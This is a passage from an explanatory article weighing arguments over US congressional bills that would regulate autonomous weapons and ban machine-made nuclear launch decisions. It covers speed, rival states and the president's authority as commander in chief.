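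Opponents of new rules have mainly argued for speed, which is also the White House's theme in NSPM-11. Senator Mike Rounds has warned that policies on this technology go out of date quickly. That is a bigger problem for a statute than for a directive, because a statute is harder to correct. The draft already contains errors. A Pentagon office could fix one of them, a confusing cross-reference, in weeks, but Congress might take a year. The three-year renewals would also take time from engineers and reviewers. The argument about outdated rules is much weaker against the nuclear ban, because a requirement that a person decide on a launch does not go out of date when the software improves.

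The White House has also pointed to less careful rivals. If an enemy's drones could choose targets in a second, a force that had to wait for approval might lose. But the committee's draft would not require approval for each target, and it exempts supervised defences against fast attacks. The concern applies more if the duty to monitor every weapon is read strictly, because an enemy could then disable a drone by jamming its communications link. For nuclear weapons, the United States has never made its restraint depend on Russia or China enacting the same rule.

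The main constitutional objection to the bills rests on the president's authority as commander in chief. Trump cited that authority in December 2020 when he vetoed that year's defence bill, arguing that its limits on withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, Germany and South Korea were unconstitutional because the president decides where troops go. Congress overrode the veto, and the limits became law.

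The Constitution also gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. A law on how the Pentagon designs and tests weapons fits well within that power. A law telling a president how to fight a particular battle would be more doubtful, and an order to stop using an autonomous weapon in the middle of a war could come close to that. The nuclear ban would not limit when a president could order a launch. Senator Slotkin's office cites the president's authority in support of the ban, arguing that the decision should belong to the commander in chief alone and not to a machine.
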